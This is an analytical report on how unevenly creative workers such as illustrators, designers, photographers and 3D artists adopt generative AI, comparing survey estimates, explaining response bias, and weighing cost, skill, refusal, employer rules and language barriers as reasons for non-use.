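# Unequal use of generative AI among creative workers, and whether non-users are left behind

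## What would a technological divide among creative workers consist of?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from instructions or examples. It came into wide use in 2022 and 2023 and has spread unevenly through the creative trades. In this report, a creative worker is anyone who earns at least part of their income from making artistic, literary, musical, design or audiovisual work, such as an illustrator, session musician, game artist or actor. Some creative workers now use generative AI every day, while others cannot or refuse to.

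A technological divide is a lasting difference between groups in access to a technology, in skilled use of it, or in what they gain from it. If an illustrator takes up a tool a year after her neighbour, that delay alone is not a divide. The common worry is that creative workers who don't use generative AI will lose work, pay or standing.

### What the tools do in each trade

Illustrators and graphic designers have a wide choice of tools. With the image model that OpenAI released on November 4, 2026, users can edit a picture repeatedly without changing its characters or brand details, or turn a mascot into a looping animation. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's output is 4 billion images a week. Ideogram, which sells image software to designers, offers edits to part of a picture that leave the rest unchanged, automatic resizing of adverts, and editable text.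 Both companies are describing their own products, so their pages are better evidence of what the tools are for than of how often they work.

*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a small test in which thirteen production professionals ranked images from one OpenAI model above real photographs overall, though the model had no statistically clear lead when they compared the two directly. The sample is small, and the company behind the test sells AI images. Still, even without a clear lead, the result is bad news for photographers whose buyers want only an adequate picture.

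AI-generated film has reached cinemas. 李 (2026), in *首部AI电影进院线* (roughly, "First AI film reaches cinemas"), reports on the Chinese science-fiction feature *Sanxingdui*, released on October 23. AI generated every image in it and part of the sound. Its producer said it cost around ten million yuan and would have cost at least 300 million by conventional means. An AI film-maker saw a few dozen names in the credits, where a computer-animated film used to list hundreds. The film had taken only 1.68 million yuan by November 2. Other productions use AI alongside human performers. Priestley (2026), in *'World’s First' Hybrid Film Production Platform Debuts*, describes a system that combines live performances with AI-generated settings, shots and effects. In *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a feature due in cinemas on December 4, the singer Grimes speaks her own part while software renders her likeness, according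 to gen-ai.news' *Grimes is going to star in an AI movie that’s coming to theaters* (2026).

Writers use chatbots to draft and edit. Music generators turn a written description into a finished song with vocals, and game studios can use text, image and code models for dialogue, concept art and programming. *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Vu and Laghaei, 2026), a study of Canada's creative sector, found that the sector uses AI mostly for tasks where mistakes have minor consequences, such as editing, making graphics and drafting.

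Economists often measure exposure to generative AI rather than its use. They define exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that a generative model could do or speed up, so an illustrator counts as exposed even if they have never used an image generator. Vu and Laghaei instead define it as the likelihood that a worker encounters an AI system on the job. They estimate that 61% of Canada's creative-sector workers are in high-exposure occupations, compared with 56% of the whole workforce.

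### How creative workers earn a living

The most complete recent data on artists' finances come from the *National Survey of Artists* (2025), for which Rugg, Gandhi and colleagues at the research organisation NORC questioned 2,618 artists in the United States between September and November 2024. They weighted the answers to represent the country. Respondents had to practise an art as more than a hobbyist or student, make work for an audience beyond friends and family, have some outside recognition as an artist, and spend time on their art in a typical week.

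| Situation in the past year | Share | Among |
|---|---|---|
| Had any paid work | 80% | all artists |
| Had two or more jobs | 37% | all artists |
| Self-employed in the main job | 50% | artists with a job |
| Main job part-time | 61% | artists with a job |
| At least one temporary job | 48% | artists with a job |
| Earned under $2,500 from the main job | 27% | artists with a job |
| Had paid sick leave | 23% | all artists |
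| Had help with professional development | 9% | all artists |

Median earnings from the main job were $15,000. When asked about the coming month, 57% of artists said they were at least somewhat worried about food, housing, energy bills, debts, medical costs, or getting as many hours of work as they wanted.

These figures probably overstate the insecurity of creative workers as a whole. The definition is broad enough to cover 18% of American adults, and 22% of the artists with a job earned nothing from arts-related jobs. Rugg and colleagues also left out people who do only design, because designers tend to hold steadier jobs. This is a large omission, since the National Endowment for the Arts counts designers as about 37% of the artist labour force, and the new image tools are plainly useful to them.

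Even so, the survey is relevant to AI use because half of working artists have no employer in their main job to buy a licence, set a policy or pay for a week of training. A freelancer who spends a week learning a tool does so unpaid, and she bears the loss if the tool turns out to be useless to her. A salaried designer in a bank's marketing department is better protected from that loss, but her manager can tell her which tools to use.

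### Access, skill and benefit

Internet scholars have studied technological inequality for three decades and distinguish three levels of divide. An invented example shows what each would mean for creative workers. Marta is a freelance illustrator who makes her living from picture books, packaging and the occasional menu for a local café.

Research on technological divides began with access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, studied who had telephones and computers. Its *Falling Through the Net II* (1998) found that computer ownership was rising across the country, but a significant gap by race and income remained. Marta would be on the wrong side of such a gap if she could not afford a subscription or lived where the vendor does not sell. The China-based participants in *Generative AI in the Wild* (2024), for example, had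 limited access to American tools. Price is becoming less of an obstacle. In October 2026 the design company Canva opened its own image model to all its users, not only paying ones, according to gen-ai.news' *Canva releases its first image generation model* (2026).

A technological divide among creative workers could include differences in how well they use generative AI, as well as whether they use it. Hargittai (2001), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, objected that dividing people into users and non-users hides the differences among users. She watched web users from a New Jersey county look for information online and found that they varied widely in how long they took. With generative AI, finishing a work can take much longer than getting a first result. An illustrator can get a charming fox from an image generator in a minute, but a picture book may need the same fox on twenty-four pages,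 anatomically correct and in the publisher's colours. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, describes a short film that took one film-maker 242 hours.

There is some evidence that this kind of skill determines who gains from generative AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found that access to generative AI raised average performance on their tasks. The ability to draw out, filter and check a model's output predicted who improved, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People weak in this ability gained little and sometimes did worse. The study covered education and knowledge work, so its findings may not hold for illustration, but they suggest that a good illustrator could be poor at using generative AI.

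The third level is benefit. In *The third-level digital divide*, Van Deursen and Helsper (2015) studied a representative sample of the Dutch population and concluded that people of higher social status got more out of the internet, even though they did not use it more extensively. Suppose Marta masters the tools and halves the time a packaging job takes her. If the client then halves her fee, she earns no more per hour than before. A better-known illustrator with the same skill might keep her fee and take on twice the work. She has more bargaining power than Marta, and training in prompting would not change that.

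Gaps at one level tend to produce gaps at others. Van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues surveyed 1,101 Dutch internet users for *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality* (2017) and found that people with weaker skills did less online and so achieved less through it. They also set out two competing hypotheses about the long run: normalisation, in which falling prices let latecomers catch up, and stratification, in which the technology reproduces the inequalities that people bring to it.

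Canva's free model fits the first expectation on access, but the early signs beyond access are less encouraging. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that gender, age, education and income shaped who took up AI chatbots among Italian-speaking adults. Among users, training and skill were associated with more productive use, but half had received no training. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024), which applies the same three levels to generative AI, suggests that experience with older software may not carry over because the technology is probabilistic, so the same instruction can give different results.

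### People who cannot and people who will not

Non-use among creative workers is often not a deprivation, though all this research mostly treats it as one. A non-user is a creative worker who does not use generative AI for work, for whatever reason. Refusal means choosing not to use the tools on ethical, artistic or professional grounds, despite being able to.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 visual artists, of whom 85% never used generative AI in their work and 99% disliked it. One illustrator tried two image generators but refused to keep using them after learning that their makers had used artists' work without permission. Another tried to make still images and short animations but never got a usable result. This case is harder to classify, because the artist had access to the tools and was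 willing to use them, and might return when they improve. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards opponents, because they recruited largely through one author's social network and presented the survey as a study of AI's impact on the workplace.

A cheaper subscription or a course might help creative workers who cannot use generative AI tools, but it would do nothing for those who object to how companies built them. A client with a tight deadline may not care why a worker doesn't use the tools.

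Adoption means using generative AI for paid creative work, and an adoption figure is of little use unless it specifies how often workers use the technology, for which tasks and with which kind of tool. An artist who asks a chatbot for marketing keywords but draws every line by hand may or may not be counted as a user. This is one reason estimates range from about 15% in this survey to 86% in an Adobe survey of young digital content creators that Vu and Laghaei cite.

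### Four ways non-use can affect a career

Marta, who has decided not to use AI, could face all four situations in the same month. A rival who uses it offers a publisher the same cover in half the time. The packaging firm now wants six drafts by Friday. The café makes its own menu in Canva. A second publisher hires her because its contracts forbid AI.

Competition from users occurs when a non-user loses work, such as a cover commission, because a rival with AI offers more, works faster or charges less. Comparing the incomes of users and non-users is a poor test of this on its own, because people who took up the tools early may already have been busier or better connected. Such a difference, which existed before adoption and can be mistaken for an effect of AI, is called a selection effect. Records that follow the same people from before they adopted the tools are much better evidence. Experiments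 that assign the tools at random remove the problem, but they usually measure speed and quality, and a faster illustrator does not necessarily get the contract.

The packaging firm has set an AI requirement. A client or employer can demand AI use or AI skills openly, or can set deadlines and fees on the assumption that workers already have them. Researchers can find some open demands in job adverts and contracts, but they would miss others. For example, one respondent to Jiang and colleagues had a boss who told staff that a future in the company depended on embracing AI. Unspoken requirements have to be inferred from fees and turnaround times for the same kind of job over several years, and even then a tighter deadline may only reflect a tighter budget.

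The café is an example of displacement. The client uses AI instead of hiring someone, so users and non-users both lose the job. Vu and Laghaei expect this kind of use by non-professionals to affect creative workers more than any use of AI within their own occupations. Displacement harms everyone in the trade, but it is easily confused with competition and AI requirements, which harm non-users in particular.

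In a hypothetical market of 100 commissions a year, illustrators who use AI and illustrators who do not start with 50 each. Competition alone would leave the total at 100 but might shift the split to 70 for users and 30 for non-users. Displacement alone might cut the total to 60, with 30 for each group. Non-users lose 20 commissions in both cases and would probably describe the loss in the same way. Learning the tools could win the work back in the first case but not in the second, where the work no longer exists. Competition and displacement can also occur together. If clients' own use of AI removes 20 commissions, split evenly between the groups, and users then take 10 from non-users, users end up with 50 and non-users with 30. Users then appear unaffected, even though the total has fallen by a fifth.

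Evidence of displacement therefore has to include the total number of commissions. If clients are using generative AI instead of hiring artists, commissions should fall for artists who use AI and for those who don't. They should also fall further for tasks the models do well than for tasks they do badly, since a general slump would hit both. Asking clients what they did instead of hiring would help. Asking artists is less informative. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 80% believed that they compete with generative AI, but this could mean competing with other artists who use it or losing work to clients who use it themselves.

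The second publisher belongs to an AI-free market, in which buyers, venues or publishers ban AI or pay more for work made without it. Not using AI is an advantage there. The prices buyers actually pay for comparable work made with and without AI would help show that such a market exists, since buyers can say they prefer human work without paying more for it. How much the market matters depends on the share of a trade's income that comes from such buyers. The bans must also be enforceable, and the burden of proof can fall on the artist. One artist in the survey, who does not use AI and fears a false accusation, now records the making of most pieces.

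## How many creative workers use generative AI, and which ones?

Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the image generator Firefly, surveyed creative professionals in the United States in March 2026. According to its report, *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026), only 1% did not use AI at all, and the average respondent spent 19 hours a week with it. A few months earlier, Jiang and colleagues found that 85% of 378 visual artists never used generative AI in their work. Adoption probably rose in between, but not enough to explain the gap, which also reflects the very different people the two surveys reached.

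Other surveys fall between these extremes. In 2025, the Strategic National Arts Alumni Project (SNAAP), a non-profit at the University of Texas at Austin, questioned over 2,000 arts and design graduates of more than 100 American colleges for its Pulse Survey on AI and Work. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* reports that 52% already used generative AI professionally and 90% were sceptical about it. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* lists copyright, privacy and the environment among their worries. Since the shares of users and sceptics add up to 142%, at least 42% of respondents were both, which is about four in five of the users.

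*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* (Makridis) reports a lower figure for frequent use of AI, about one in four employees in artistic occupations, compared with about one in five workers overall. The underlying research, *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), used data from the polling company Gallup from 2023 to 2025, so the figure doesn't include the past year's growth. In New Zealand, the culture ministry found that 65% of creatives who use digital tools also use generative AI, according to IFACCA's *New Zealand creatives embrace digital tools* (2026).

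Companies that sell to creative workers run many of the other surveys. Envato, which sells stock images and templates, surveyed 1,033 creatives and found that 58% use AI every day, according to May's *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (2026). Epidemic Sound, which licenses music, found that 94% of online content creators use AI tools, according to Net Influencer's *Over 90 Percent of Creators Use AI as Licensing Gaps Persist*. Surveys by such companies don't always produce high figures. Poliigon, which sells materials to 3D artists, found that only 22% of them use AI regularly, according to 80 Level's *Despite the Hype, Only 22% of 3D Artists Regularly Use AI*. Adobe also got lower figures in a second survey, described in its *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026).

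| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, March 2026 | Over 400 US creative professionals; recruitment not stated | Any use of AI | 99% |
| Epidemic Sound, via Net Influencer | 3,000 UK and US content creators, in online interviews | Any use of AI tools | 94% |
| New Zealand's culture ministry, via IFACCA | Creatives who use digital tools, from a survey of the general public | Any use of generative AI | 65% |
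| Envato, via May | 1,033 creatives | Daily use of AI | 58% |
| SNAAP, via Creative Bloq | Over 2,000 US arts and design graduates | Professional use of generative AI | 52% |
| Adobe, June 2026 | US creative professionals with some familiarity with AI | Daily use of AI | 34–41%, depending on discipline |
| Gallup, via Makridis | US employees in artistic occupations, from Gallup's panel | Frequent use of AI | About 25% |
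| Poliigon, via 80 Level | 3D artists | Regular use of AI | 22% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly through social media | Any use of generative AI at work | 15% |

Differing definitions explain part of this spread, but not the gap between the first and last rows, because both of those surveys count even occasional use.

### How recruitment changes the result

Suppose a town has 200 illustrators, half of whom use AI, and a researcher invites all of them to a survey. If 30% of the users reply but only 10% of the non-users do, the researcher gets replies from 30 users and 10 non-users and reports that 75% of illustrators use AI. If the response rates were reversed, the result would be 25%, even though everyone answered truthfully in both cases. Inviting 20,000 illustrators would not help, because the same response rates would produce the same wrong answer with more apparent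 precision.

In any population, if *p* is the true share of users and users are *r* times as likely as non-users to answer a survey, the share of users in the survey will be *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). The formula can also be solved for *r* to show how uneven the response must have been for a given true share to produce the reported one.

If half of visual artists use generative AI, non-users would have to be nearly six times as likely as users to answer before a survey found only 15% using it. That large a difference is plausible when artists pass the invitation on to one another, especially where many of them dislike AI and the survey's stated subject is its effect on their work. Adobe's result is harder to explain by who chose to answer. Even if four in five creative professionals used AI, users would have to be about 25 times as likely to answer before only 1% of respondents were non-users,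 so Adobe's respondents were probably an unusual group to begin with.

Their line of work may be one reason. For Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), the company and the research firm Advanis surveyed over 400 creative professionals and over 400 marketers. The results are largely about advertising campaigns, fast turnaround and large volumes of images. Someone who makes banner adverts in a marketing department has more use for an image generator than a portrait painter does, and may have less choice about using one.

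A later Adobe survey also casts doubt on the 1% figure. Respondents to that survey, which ran at the end of April 2026, did not know which company was behind it, according to Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026). About two in five American graphic designers said they used AI daily, and the shares in other disciplines were slightly lower. In the March survey, 82% of creatives used AI for at least six hours a week. Both results could be right if many people use AI for long stretches on a few days a week, but it seems more likely that the March survey reached heavier users.

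Adobe's April survey also screened out anyone who was not at all familiar with AI and discarded their answers. This must raise the reported share of users, though probably not by much, because few working designers can have been entirely unfamiliar with AI by spring 2026.

Surveys that aren't mainly about AI are less prone to this problem, because people's feelings about AI don't determine whether they answer. New Zealand's figure comes from a survey of cultural participation, for which the ministry chose 2,000 adults to represent the population. Gallup asks about AI in its general workforce studies and recruits its panel at random. But neither survey covers exactly the right people. A survey of cultural participation can count hobby painters as creatives, and Gallup's figure covers only employees.

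### What counts as use

In a hypothetical group of 100 illustrators, 70 have tried generative AI, 50 use it every month, 25 use it every day and 15 put generated images into work they sell. A survey could accurately report any of these numbers as the share who "use AI". Differences in response rates can widen the range further. If illustrators who have tried AI are three times as likely to answer as those who haven't, a survey asking whether they have ever tried it would find 88%. If those who don't sell work containing generated images are three times as likely to answer as those who do, a survey asking only about such work would find 6%.

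The share of creative workers who count as AI users depends heavily on whether a survey measures weekly or daily use. Adobe's June report divided nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan into four groups by their attitudes and habits. Most people in the largest group, which Adobe calls the "pragmatic middle" (41% of respondents), use AI at least weekly, but only 25% of the group use it daily. Across all four groups, about 30% of respondents use AI every day.

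The same report also measures how much AI does in each of six tasks: it helps with some aspects, does a substantial amount of the task, or performs it. The first column below combines all three levels, and the second leaves out people for whom AI only helps with some aspects.

| Task | Any use of AI | AI does a substantial amount or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Researching references and styles | 86% | 45% |
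| Brainstorming | 83% | 38% |
| Preparing final files | 74% | 39% |
| Revising after feedback | 67% | 32% |
| Organising files | 65% | 37% |
| Reviewing work with colleagues or clients | 56% | 27% |

The stricter definition roughly halves most of the figures. It may also explain why Adobe's two June reports seem to contradict each other. In the other report, only 24% of American creative professionals use generative AI in reviews with collaborators. That is far below 56% but close to 27%, so the report probably counts only the heavier use.

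Even when 94% of a group uses AI, that use can be quite modest. Net Influencer reports that the most common use among Epidemic Sound's content creators was enhancing or marketing their content, and only 46% used AI for this. In New Zealand, nearly half of creative workers used generative AI to support or refine ideas, but only a third used it to produce art or other creative work, according to IFACCA.

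Respondents or the survey company decide what counts as using AI "regularly" or "frequently". Some surveys also ask about AI in general, which could include older automatic features in editing software. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, widening the question from image generators to all generative AI lowered the share who never used it only from 88% to 85%.

Percentages can also mislead when they cover only some creative workers. AcademicJobs' *65% of New Zealand Creatives Using Generative AI, Latest Survey Shows* omits the ministry's condition that these creatives already use digital tools. If a third of the country's creatives used no digital tools, and therefore no AI, the true share would be about 43%. Similarly, Adobe surveyed over 16,000 creators in eight countries, and 75% of those who use creative AI or have tried it described it as integrated into their work or essential to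 it, according to eWeek's *Adobe Says 87% of Creators See AI Driving Growth*. That figure excludes creators who have never tried it.

Some people may also hide their use. More than half of the creatives in Envato's survey don't tell clients they use AI, according to May. An illustrator who hides it from clients might also hide it from a researcher, particularly one recommended by other artists. This would make adoption look lower in circles where using AI is considered shameful, though there is no good way to tell by how much.

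For American creative workers, SNAAP's 52% is the most useful single estimate of professional use in late 2025. The sample is fairly large and covers many fields, and SNAAP doesn't sell software. However, the sample leaves out artists without a degree, and having AI in the survey's title may have attracted people with strong views. Frequent use is less common, with estimates from about a quarter to two-fifths, excluding Envato's figure. Professional use and frequent use have both probably risen since. In Envato's previous survey, of over 1,700 creatives, nearly half used AI daily, according to Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art*. In the latest one, 58% did, though some of that increase could come from a different mix of respondents.

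### Differences between disciplines

SNAAP found that creatives were more likely to use AI if their work already depended on digital tools. In its documentary about the survey, an architect uses AI to turn drawings into 3D models, and a graphic designer uses it to extend small images into large backdrops. According to Creative Bloq, illustrators and other visual artists were more wary than other creatives, partly because they resented technology companies for profiting from their work.

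Adobe found a similar but weaker pattern among American professionals. Daily use was 41% among graphic designers, 39% in photography, 38% in video and 34% among illustrators. The percentages in the report are consistent with groups of 123 designers, 102 photography professionals, 93 video professionals and 85 illustrators, which add up to the 403 American professionals in its companion report. In groups this small, the seven-point gap between designers and illustrators could easily be due to chance. The difference in attitudes is somewhat clearer, with 25% of illustrators sceptical of AI or against it, compared with 13% of graphic designers.

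The daily-use percentages don't fit those group sizes as neatly as the others do. Adobe may have asked fewer people that question, perhaps only those who use AI, in which case daily use in each discipline as a whole would be even lower.

The differences within a discipline can be much larger. According to Adobe, 58% of American photography professionals make substantial use of generative AI to remove distractions from backgrounds, and half do so to combine several images. Only 8% use it when setting up cameras and lights. A wedding photographer could therefore take every picture without AI and still count as a heavy user because of the editing. In video, 49% of American creators, including hobbyists, make substantial use of generative AI for visual effects, while 13% of video professionals use AI in filming.

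3D artists don't fit SNAAP's explanation well. Their work is entirely digital, yet only 22% in Poliigon's survey used AI regularly. 80 Level found that only 9% of companies banned AI entirely and 46% had no restrictions, so company bans can't explain much of the low use. Creative Bloq's *3D artists are shunning AI generators, survey suggests* interprets the low figure as being about image generators in particular. A flat picture is of limited use to someone who needs a model that an animator can turn and move, so digital work may encourage adoption only where the tools produce something workers can use.

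The example also shows why exposure is a poor substitute for adoption. On the index Makridis uses, special effects artists and animators have an exposure of 0.54, meaning a language model could plausibly perform or assist with about half of their tasks. Composers and music directors score 0.70, actors 0.18, and dancers 0.04.

Evidence on use in the performing arts is less developed. In late July 2026, Annie Dorsen and the research centre SMU DataArts were still collecting answers for an American survey of theatre, dance and live music, according to the Hawaiʻi State Foundation on Culture and the Arts' *Survey real-world impacts of generative AI on performing artists* (2026). The survey covers creative work and administration separately, which should help, since a dancer can use a chatbot to write grant applications without using one for choreography. Surveys of online content creators can't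 replace this evidence, even when a music company pays for them, because making videos with licensed music is a different job from composing or performing it.

### Age and experience

A survey of British creatives by Queen Mary University of London found that generative AI adoption was higher among younger people. HKU Common Core's *A review of Generative AI in Creative Industries and Cultural Professions*, which covers 57 studies, found that younger professionals tend to regard AI as just another digital tool, while senior ones worry that their expertise will become obsolete.

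Adobe, by contrast, found that 18% of American professionals with one or two years' experience used AI daily, compared with 35% of those with three to five years, 47% of those with six to nine, and 39% of those with ten or more. The newest group seems to have included only 41 people, but the gap between 18% and 47% is still unlikely to be due to chance. Excitement about AI was also lower among the youngest professionals, at 39% of those aged 18 to 24 compared with 54% of those aged 25 to 34.

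These findings are compatible if "younger" mostly means people in their late twenties and thirties. They may have enough experience to judge a model's output and still be young enough to have changed their habits easily. Someone in a first job has more to gain from practice than from speed. Several of the 18- to 24-year-olds in Adobe's survey said they wanted to learn from their own mistakes, and others objected to how companies had used artists' work.

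Beginners in creative work are also not necessarily young. Adobe reports that people training to enter creative work use AI more broadly than established professionals do, but 93% of these trainees were switching from another career. A forty-year-old accountant learning graphic design would count as a beginner, and might already have used AI at the office for years.

### Gender

Most of the evidence on gender comes from outside the creative trades. Queen Mary University of London found a gender gap in British creatives' experiences of generative AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean a gap in use. The best available numbers on use are for students. At Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, 89.0% of men and 78.6% of women used generative AI, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), so women were almost twice as likely as men to be non-users. *Generative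 AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, the study of Italian-speaking adults, also found that gender shaped who took up AI chatbots.

Neither study is about creative workers, and asking a chatbot about an essay is different from designing for a client. The gap between men and women could be larger in creative work, or it could disappear among people in the same discipline. If women in creative work do use AI less than men, any penalty for not using it would affect women more.

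*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, notes that transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans tend to view AI much more negatively than members of dominant social groups. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 19% of respondents were transgender and 25% were disabled. This is another reason to expect fewer AI users in that sample than among visual artists in general, though it doesn't make the respondents' objections to AI any less real.

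### Employees, freelancers and organisations

Gallup's figure of one in four covers only employees, so it leaves out the many artists who work for themselves. There is only indirect evidence on whether freelancers use generative AI more or less than employees do. Most of the artists who told Jiang and colleagues that their superiors encouraged AI use were formally employed. Those who reported discouragement were mostly freelancers or worked directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and reputation. This suggests that employees use generative AI more, at least among visual artists. But freelancers who make adverts have very different clients from those who illustrate books, so an average for all freelancers might not describe either group well.

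Employers can also help their staff learn about AI. According to Creative Bloq, one creative director in SNAAP's documentary works for an advertising agency that has a specialist to follow developments in AI and teach the rest of the staff. An illustrator working alone would have to do this in their own time. Staff at small agencies are in much the same position, because their employers can rarely afford a specialist.

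Having an employer does not guarantee such help. Capacity's *The State of AI & the Arts 2026* (2026), a survey of 214 arts and culture organisations, found that staff were adopting AI faster than their organisations. According to International Arts Manager's *Arts organisations using AI more but struggling to move beyond individual experimentation*, 59% of respondents reported that use had grown since 2025, but 69% described it as individual experimentation and 73% used AI for basic, one-off tasks. A museum may therefore have several enthusiastic users but no training for other staff, so counting it as an adopter would be a poor guide to whether any one employee uses the tools.

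### Who can afford the risk

SNAAP's survey suggests that adoption also depends on security. According to Creative Bloq, the documentary reports that creatives are more likely to adopt AI if they can "afford the risk". In a related paper, Joanna Woronkowicz, a senior research fellow at SNAAP, and her team argue that inequality depends partly on whose work AI takes over and partly on which workers have suitable conditions and enough time, training and trust to benefit from it.

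The subscription is probably the smallest part of the risk of using generative AI. Weeks of unpaid learning can be a much larger loss, and using AI can also damage a worker's reputation. An illustrator with only three clients may not be able to absorb the loss of one who objects to AI, as an illustrator with thirty could.

Creative Bloq gives no figure for the difference in adoption, so it could be large or small. It is also unclear how much of it comes from income rather than other kinds of security, such as a permanent contract or an established name.

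In Adobe's survey, creators who earn money from their work were more often excited about AI than creators as a whole (63% to 58%), and they were among the heaviest daily users. Adobe concludes that people with experience, a stable way of working or a financial incentive are more willing to use AI in their work. But a survey taken at a single time can't show whether successful creators adopt AI because they can afford to experiment or whether AI helped them succeed. If the first explanation is right, any comparison of users' and non-users' incomes will contain a selection effect.

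Security can't fully explain who adopts generative AI, though. Three-quarters of the visual artists who responded to Jiang and colleagues made their living primarily through art, and hardly any used generative AI. Some had tried the tools and stopped, so what it took to try them was not the obstacle for those artists.

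## What stops the others: are they unable or unwilling?

Creative workers who don't use generative AI may be unable to, refuse to, or doubt that it would help them. Among the designers and visual artists in recent surveys, refusal and doubt seem to explain more non-use than lack of access does. But researchers usually recruit online and often only in English, so they are least likely to reach the people with the biggest access problems.

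### Money and unpaid time

A subscription of $20 a month would cost $240 a year, or 1.6% of the $15,000 that the median working artist in NORC's American survey earned from a main job. More than a quarter of working artists earned less than $2,500 from their main job, though some of them had a second job. At $2,500, the subscription would take nearly 10% of earnings.

Creative workers may need more than one AI subscription. For *Generative AI in the creative sector*, Carter, Foster and colleagues interviewed ten creative practitioners in New Zealand in late 2025, in fields ranging from film music to textiles. Several found that no single product met their needs, so they used a changing mix of tools from different companies. Three subscriptions at $20 a month each would cost $720 a year, or 29% of a $2,500 annual income.

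The tools don't necessarily pay for themselves either. One interviewee's firm had record output and revenue, but its profits had hardly changed, which Carter and colleagues attribute to the cost of the tools. Interviewees also used AI mostly for administration and other unpaid tasks. Saving time on these tasks brings in money only if the worker can fill that time with a paid job.

Most online tools run on the vendor's computers, so an ordinary laptop is enough. An artist who wants to run an image model at home, perhaps to keep a client's drawings off another company's servers, needs a powerful graphics card. A $1,500 card would cost a tenth of the median artist's yearly earnings from a main job.

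Learning to use generative AI can cost more than the software. An illustrator who spends 40 hours practising when she could have earned $25 an hour gives up $1,000, enough for four years of a $20-a-month subscription. If she had no commissions that week, she loses no fees, but she could have spent the time looking for clients. Most artists would also have to teach themselves, since few in NORC's survey had any help with professional development.

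Not understanding the technology does not seem to stop people from using it. Some New Zealand interviewees said they didn't know what AI was or how it worked, and some described other kinds of software as generative AI, but most had used or explored the tools anyway. Lack of skill may matter more once people start using the tools. Some interviewees found that checking and correcting the output took more time than the tools saved.

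### Employers' rules and confidential work

Some creative workers are not allowed to use AI on a job, whatever they think of it. One graphic designer who responded to Jiang and colleagues had clients whose data-protection rules and non-disclosure agreements ruled it out. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a worker to share a client's confidential material. A concept artist who uploads an unreleased game character to an online image generator is sending it to an outside company, and could breach the agreement by doing so even if nobody there looks at it.

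Even without a ban, uncertainty can discourage people from using AI. The practitioners who spoke to Carter and colleagues were unsure who owned a generative model's output, and some had clients who considered AI a risk to their reputation. One interviewee in the screen industry said that funding applications had begun to include questions about AI use, and worried that an honest answer might hurt an applicant's chances. Someone who depends on one grant a year might avoid AI to be safe.

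Outright bans probably explain little of the non-use overall, as Poliigon's survey of 3D artists suggested. Some workers under a ban may also not want to use generative AI anyway. An illustrator and comics artist told Jiang and colleagues that not using it was part of the reason many of their clients had come to them.

### Languages and art traditions

An artist with money, time and permission may still find that the tools do their kind of work badly. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) describes a South African teacher who tried ChatGPT several times in Sepedi, one of the country's official languages. The answers contained errors of meaning and grammar, and he stopped prompting it in Sepedi. Other teachers stopped using local languages with Meta AI after it rejected their requests. Models have improved since then, so this may no longer be true of Sepedi.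 However, a novelist needs a tool with a much better command of the language than a teacher explaining a concept does, so the problem could last longer in literature than in the classroom.

Image generators have similar weaknesses. New Zealand practitioners told Carter and colleagues that the tools drew tā moko, traditional Māori tattoos, as scribbles and produced Pacific Islanders instead of Māori people. Some creators therefore kept AI out of projects centred on the Māori world. Interviewees also objected to storing sensitive Māori material on overseas servers. A more accurate model would fix the images but not the storage problem, so some of these creators would probably still refuse to use AI.

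Content filters and biases can also limit how useful language models are for creative work, even to people who can pay for them. According to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, earlier research found that moderation systems made the models less useful to comedians from minorities, because the systems suppressed material by and about marginalised people. In another study, queer artists struggled with the social and stylistic biases of the models they tried, but still found them useful for minor tasks such as drafting emails to clients.

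### Poorer countries

In developed countries, 67% of people have basic digital skills, compared with 28% in developing countries, according to UNESCO's *Reshaping Policies for Creativity* (2026). These figures cover whole populations, and professional artists are probably more skilled than other people in their countries because many already work on computers. The gap among artists could therefore be much smaller.

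Governments in poorer countries are somewhat less likely to help artists acquire such skills. UNESCO found that 93% of developed countries and 81% of developing countries reported measures to promote artists' digital skills between 2021 and 2024, up from 77% and 67% in the previous four years. In *Building on strong foundations*, a chapter of the same report, Pratt (2026) adds that the share of countries with programmes to teach digital creation rose from 49% to 63%. These percentages are a poor measure of how many people learned anything, because a country with one short course counts the same as a country that trains thousands of artists.

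Nobody has good figures on how artists in most poorer countries use AI. Only 39% of developing countries have any statistics or studies on access to digital media, and UNESCO notes a general lack of data on how artists use digital tools.

*Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (2026) compares barriers to AI at work in the Global South and elsewhere. Respondents named high subscription costs most often, followed by limited regional availability and restrictions by employers or institutions. This ranking is only a rough guide, because the whole sample had 36 people and they were not specifically creative workers. One of the three respondents who were born and worked in the Global South reported a restriction, compared with 50% of those who were born and worked outside it, but three people are too few for a reliable comparison.

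Some people expect AI to help creative workers in poorer countries most. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that cheaper production is moving creative capacity away from Hollywood, London and New York, and points to the spread of AI film festivals in Latin America and the Middle East. This is plausible, since a director who could never afford a visual-effects team gains more from a cheap substitute than a studio that already has a team. But the festivals show that people are making films, not whether they earn a living from them. The benefits would also go to those who can get and use the tools, so the gap between countries could narrow while the gaps within them grew.

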